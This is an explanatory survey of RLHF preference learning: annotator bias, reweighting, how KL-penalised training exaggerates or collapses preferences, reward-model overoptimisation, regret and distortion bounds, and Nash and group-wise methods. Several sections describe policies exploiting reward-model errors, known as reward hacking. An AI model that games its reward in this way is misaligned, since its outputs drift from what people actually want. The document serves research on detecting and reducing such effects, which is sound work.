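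Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same labels, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve features of the base model.

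If two models fitted to the same labels rank "Love" and "Freedom" differently, at most one of them can match the annotators. The experiment can't show which, if either, because nobody asked the annotators to rank these words. The models probably differ because preference datasets contain few comparisons relevant to this ranking, so the labels barely constrain the scores, which still reflect the base model's biases. If so, one-word answers exaggerate how much the base model affects scores for the long responses that annotators usually compare.

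The base model still influences how reward models judge long responses. In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues report that reward models rank their own base model's output slightly higher than other reward models do. This difference remained when they separated the reward models by training data. The choice of base model also affects how well a reward model predicts people's votes, as it did for the two Skywork models trained on the same pairs.

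### Who the annotators were and what they saw

Outsiders can rarely measure how much a commercial model's annotators differ from its users. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in human labels, developers of major models have rarely reported their annotators' backgrounds since 2022. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset.

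Recruitment can change which AI people appear to prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models in conversations of their own choosing. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. They did not test reward models, but a reward model trained mainly on young people's labels would presumably learn to favour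 the style of answer young people like.

Instructions can matter as much as recruitment. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels was far more likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts than one trained on its harmlessness labels. When annotators disagree about how much a quality matters, guidelines that tell them to reward or ignore it can also replace their opinions with the buyer's. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave its 1,500 participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with little spread, while the importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

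PRISM links every rating to a detailed profile of the participant. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset covering several countries, criticises PRISM for this Western skew and a lack of diversity in values.

Even a representative sample of people can't express a preference for a response they never see. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that stressed economic and physical security over self-expression. In English, the range of values in the models' responses included just 41% of the participants' own scores. That figure excludes all cases where a participant chose an ordinary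 Llama response over the three specially selected ones, so it may exaggerate the mismatch.

They propose asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values, which raised the two percentages to 60% and 53%. They also trained language models on PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge to pick whichever response was closer to a given value. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely moved the models towards that value. With the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that models can't learn from labels a distinction that is missing from the responses, but it isn't evidence about what people prefer, because the same judge supplied the labels and marked the results.

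Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people judge the same responses. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the annotators as a whole are not a representative sample.

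### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weights in a simulation. They took 3,000 tweets with real labels for offensive language and invented two equally common types of annotator, one of which was more likely to call a tweet offensive. They removed half of that type's labels and trained a classifier on the rest. This made the classifier's predicted shares less accurate, especially when the two types differed more, but hardly changed its yes-or-no decisions. Duplicating that type's remaining labels, which has the same effect as doubling their weight, made the predicted shares about as accurate as those from a balanced pool.

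Decisions changed little because moderate errors in the shares seldom reverse a majority. Reversing one in the age example took a much more lopsided pool and a 50-point difference between the groups. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss that the annotators are unrepresentative.

Weighting didn't clearly help with hate speech, which was rare in the data, except on tweets where annotators were closely divided. The simulation is also the easiest case for weights, because the two types differed only in the characteristic Eckman and colleagues weighted by. Real annotators may differ from other people of the same age, sex and education. Suppose only 60% of annotators over 50 prefer A, compared with 80% of everyone over 50. The weighted share for A is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%, so B still wins.

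Weights also require accurate information about each annotator and at least some labels from every group. Weighting by several characteristics at once quickly produces groups with very few annotators. Petrova and colleagues avoid this by estimating separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and adding them together. This uses the data more efficiently, but it assumes that being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences as much as a Republican's. Weighting the labels doesn't add responses that annotators never saw or remove the base model's leanings.

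The developer also has to decide which population the weights should match. Suppose nine in ten of a chatbot's users are under 50, and its users have the same preferences as other people their age. Then the original 35% is the right share for its users, and weighting to the census would make it wrong. The census would be the better target if the chatbot's answers affected people who don't use it.

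## Does a model trained against an accurate reward reproduce people's preferences?

A policy can depart from people's preferences even if the reward model it was trained on is exact. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the best policy under that objective rarely matches the shares of people who prefer each response. In practice the rewards also contain errors, and training pushes the policy towards responses whose rewards are too high.

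### From a 60% share to a 98% policy

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. An exact Bradley–Terry model then scores A higher by log 1.5, or 0.405. Let q be the starting policy's probability of writing A and p the trained policy's. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

0.405p − β × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The slope in p is zero when 0.405 equals β times the change in the log odds of A. Therefore

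trained odds of A = starting odds of A × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting policy gives both responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy's odds of writing A are 1.5 to 1, so it writes A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it writes A 98% of the time.

| Starting probability of A | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
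| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.22% | 5.5% |

Only the top left cell matches the share. A small β exaggerates the majority, and a lopsided starting policy can outweigh that majority. In the bottom row, the response most people prefer hardly ever appears.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting policy gives one of two responses almost no probability, the trained policy does the same, whatever people prefer. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't prevent this. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually made one response far more probable than the other, while the reward model predicted a much more even split in people's preferences. They suspect that differences in length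 cause the starting model's imbalance. If a typical token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a text about 1,000 times less probable.

### A penalty that matches the shares

Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, the negative logarithm of the policy's probability for the response. Training then maximises the average of r − log π, where r is the score and π is that probability. Let π* be the policy proportional to e^r, which matches the reward model's shares. Since r equals log π* plus a constant, the objective equals that constant minus the KL divergence from π to π*, so it is highest when the two policies are identical. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus of this type works for every reward, except versions with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

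The method is the same as ordinary RLHF with β set to 1 and a starting policy that makes every possible text equally likely. Almost all possible texts are gibberish, and the trained models produced some gibberish too. Perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, reached 2,344 for the small language model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

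The KL divergence from the policy's relative probabilities for two responses to the reward model's predicted shares fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since a policy that gave both responses equal probability would have a divergence of 0.31 if the predicted shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. OPT's answers also doubled in length, and their entropy, a measure of variety that the bonus should increase, fell slightly.

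Matching probabilities text by text is an odd target, because an opinion's total probability then depends on how many texts express it. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 60 to 40, and the policy has ten texts that recommend coffee but only one that recommends tea. If each coffee text is 1.5 times as probable as the tea text, matching the 60 to 40 ratio, the policy recommends coffee 94% of the time. To reproduce people's opinions, one would have to group texts by the opinion they express and match each group's total probability to the share of people who hold that opinion.

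### When should a policy mirror preferences?

Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match people's preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer. If 20% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a policy that matches their preferences will give that answer 20% of the time.

When people split 60/40 between A and B, even on a question of taste, always writing A pleases more users than mirroring the split does, just as always predicting A matches more labels. Mirroring does give each member of the minority a 40% chance of getting B, which some people would consider fairer than no chance. But a chatbot can often do better than mirroring by asking the user or by covering both options.

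The case for mirroring is stronger when someone wants to learn about the population. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the right menu depends on whether customers' preferences split 90/10 or 20/80. Even then, an answer that gives the split is more useful than one sampled from it. Mirroring also makes sense when a person asks for many story ideas and wants variety.

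### Selecting the overrated responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has a score 3.5 above the mean, but a true reward only 1.8 above the mean. The rest is noise, because a response is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high. If the scores were exact, the chosen response's true reward would average 2.5 above the mean.

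In this example, the true reward still rises with n, but more slowly than the score. The true reward can fall if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison annotators made, so the reward model learned that longer is always better. The policy then keeps making its answers longer, even after they are longer than anyone wants.

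Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, and they reserved a tenth of these for testing. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

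best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

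The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels between rounds of training should raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, if the k rounds cover equal distances and the constants stay the same.

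Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. It found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits the results for these methods, though a quadratic in d fits about as well.

### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how much adding labels helps. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward.

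This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0%. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

They derive the curve from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, then

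average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. The bound holds however one uses the labels. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the most they can reveal is which of those is best, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows like √(2 log N). If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of the bound by only 37%. The formula also implies that a developer should let K grow with log(pM), since moving further adds risk without adding information.

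The theory assumes that labels contain no information about responses that nobody compared, but a neural network generalises between similar texts. The match between theory and experiment is therefore a little surprising and may not hold for other kinds of data.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model by best-of-n sampling from small Gemma models, with n up to 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the three, but the gold model, another reward model standing in for people, rated those responses lowest. Gao and Aouad and their colleagues also used a reward model in place of people. If people and gold models share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, these experiments would not detect the harm it does.

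### Low average error, high regret

A policy's regret is how far its average true reward falls short of the best possible. Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a policy trained against a reward model can have high regret even when the reward model's average error on the training data is low.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a policy that produces bad responses. Suppose one response has a true reward of 0 but the reward model scores it 2, and every other response has a true reward of 1 and is scored correctly. The starting policy, which also generated the training data, produces the bad response once in 2,000 times. The reward model's average error on the starting policy's responses is then 0.001, but a policy that maximises the score alone will produce the bad response every time. With a KL penalty of weight β,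 the optimal policy produces it 0.14% of the time if β is 1 and 92% of the time if β is 0.1.

Unless the reward model's scores are bounded, no fixed penalty weight β can always keep the trained model from favoring overrated responses. For the same average error, a response that is half as common can be twice as overrated. The penalty for moving to it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so the error in a rare enough response's score can exceed the penalty. Good calibration on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out, because those pairs come from the same distribution as the training data.

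Low error guarantees low regret if every possible response is common enough in the training data. If each response makes up at least a fraction δ of the data and the average absolute error is ε, regret is at most ε/δ, because no error can exceed ε/δ without pushing the average above ε. This bound is useful for a choice among ten products, but not for language. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so δ is practically zero.

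A more useful condition is that the policy makes no response more than C times as common as it is in the training data. The reward model's average error on the policy's responses is then at most Cε, where ε is its average error on the training data. For best-of-n sampling from the policy that wrote the training data, C is n. For RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β and scores that span a range of 1, C is at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 if β is 1 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A developer who wants to optimise strongly therefore needs a reward model with a much smaller average error on the training data.

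One can also be pessimistic, distrusting high scores where there is little data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in 2023, according to Aouad and colleagues, that a policy trained on the ordinary fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, describes an earlier method that is provably optimal if the reward model has a small expected squared error on the starting model's responses. Optimal here means that no other method could guarantee a better result from the same information, so regret may still be high.

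### Accurate but slow

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose a policy writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and A's score is higher by a gap g. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's log odds of A in proportion to

p(1 − p) × g

If a policy writes response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and A scores g higher than B, the variance of the score over the policy's own responses is p(1 − p) × g². This variance is small if the gap g is small or if the policy almost always writes the same response. With a correct gap of 0.1, training takes ten times as long to raise the probability of A from 50% to 90% as it does with a gap of 1.

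*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a policy is trained by gradient ascent on the RLHF objective, the true reward rises slowly if the reward model's scores vary little across the starting policy's responses, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward faster if its scores vary more across the policy's usual responses.

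Multiplying all the scores by ten does little to help, because it has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, and common training algorithms adjust their step size anyway. It matters more which responses get different scores. If a reward model scores correct proofs above incorrect ones but gives all incorrect ones the same score, a policy that has never written a correct proof can't learn from it, though the same model could work very well for a stronger policy. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy it will train, so we can't identify it by measuring accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

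### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

Anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which response has the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people could get half the average utility they might have had.

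Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses and unlimited labels. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness s that is the same for everyone. Someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A with probability σ(s), where σ is the logistic function. If each person gives one label and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

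(s/4) / (σ(s) − ½)

Suppose s is 5, a fifth of people value A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A over an alternative, while the majority picks the alternative only 62% of the time. The labels therefore split evenly on every pair, whether or not it includes A, so no method can distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other option.

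| Sharpness s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more reliable, because a share of choices near 100% no longer indicates how much someone cares. If people give several labels each, the same limit applies to any method that does not favour a response that loses to every other response.

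Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most the square of the best possible guarantee, and at least about s when s is large. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

A KL limit can make RLHF far worse. Suppose s is 10 and 0.02% of people value B at 1 and A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The minority's votes for B are enough to make B beat C slightly more often than A does. If annotators rarely compare A with B directly, RLHF scores B above A. Now suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, and the KL limit lets it move entirely to A or to B but not to C. RLHF moves it to B, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with s. If the two responses in a pair aren't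 drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit.

The example depends on annotators comparing responses that the starting policy hardly ever produces. Many developers instead collect comparisons between the starting policy's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform in that case.

### Nash learning

Without using scores, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same KL limit. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to randomise. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, and there is no KL limit, the policy produces each a third of the time.

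Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lowest guarantee in the table, whatever the starting policy, the KL limit and the choice of pairs, provided annotators compare every pair at least sometimes. They show that the share of people who prefer x to y, minus one half, is at most

(s/4) × (average utility of x) − (σ(s) − ½) × (average utility of y)

People prefer the Nash policy to the policy with the highest average utility at least half the time. This expression is therefore at least zero when x is the Nash policy and y is the other policy, and rearranging it gives the bound.

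A better worst case doesn't mean a better result for every population. In the 55/40/5 population, Nash learning picks the majority's choice, A, when people choose reliably and there is no KL limit. If each step in a ranking is worth the same, A has an average utility of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the Borda winner, B.

### Guarantees for groups

A model can do well on average but badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method, GLHF, that gives people different mixtures of responses according to the groups they belong to. If groups don't overlap, a developer can simply run Nash learning on each. But a woman over 60 with children belongs to three groups, and K overlapping groups can form up to 2^K combinations, many with hardly any members. GLHF keeps one mixture of responses for each group, gives each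 person a weighted average of their groups' mixtures, and updates all of those mixtures from that person's single label.

As labels accumulate, each group's distortion, measured against the best single mixture for that group, falls to at most the best guarantee for a whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. These results rely on the same assumptions about utilities and Bradley–Terry choices. They also require the developer to name the groups in advance, know who belongs to each in both training and use, and draw annotators from the people the policy will serve. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from a group, so small groups need a large dataset.

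Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion in whichever of six overlapping groups did worst. It also gives the same figures for six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen personas.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
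|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. For the group that did worst, a random coffee was better than the one Nash learning chose for the whole population.

All the policies had to stay fairly close to random choice, which limited how badly they could do. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. In these tests, people always picked the response they had rated higher. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, because the bound grows without limit as s does. With s at 4, the bound is 2.07, and the worst coffee group's distortion was 1.09 under GLHF and 1.27 under Nash learning.
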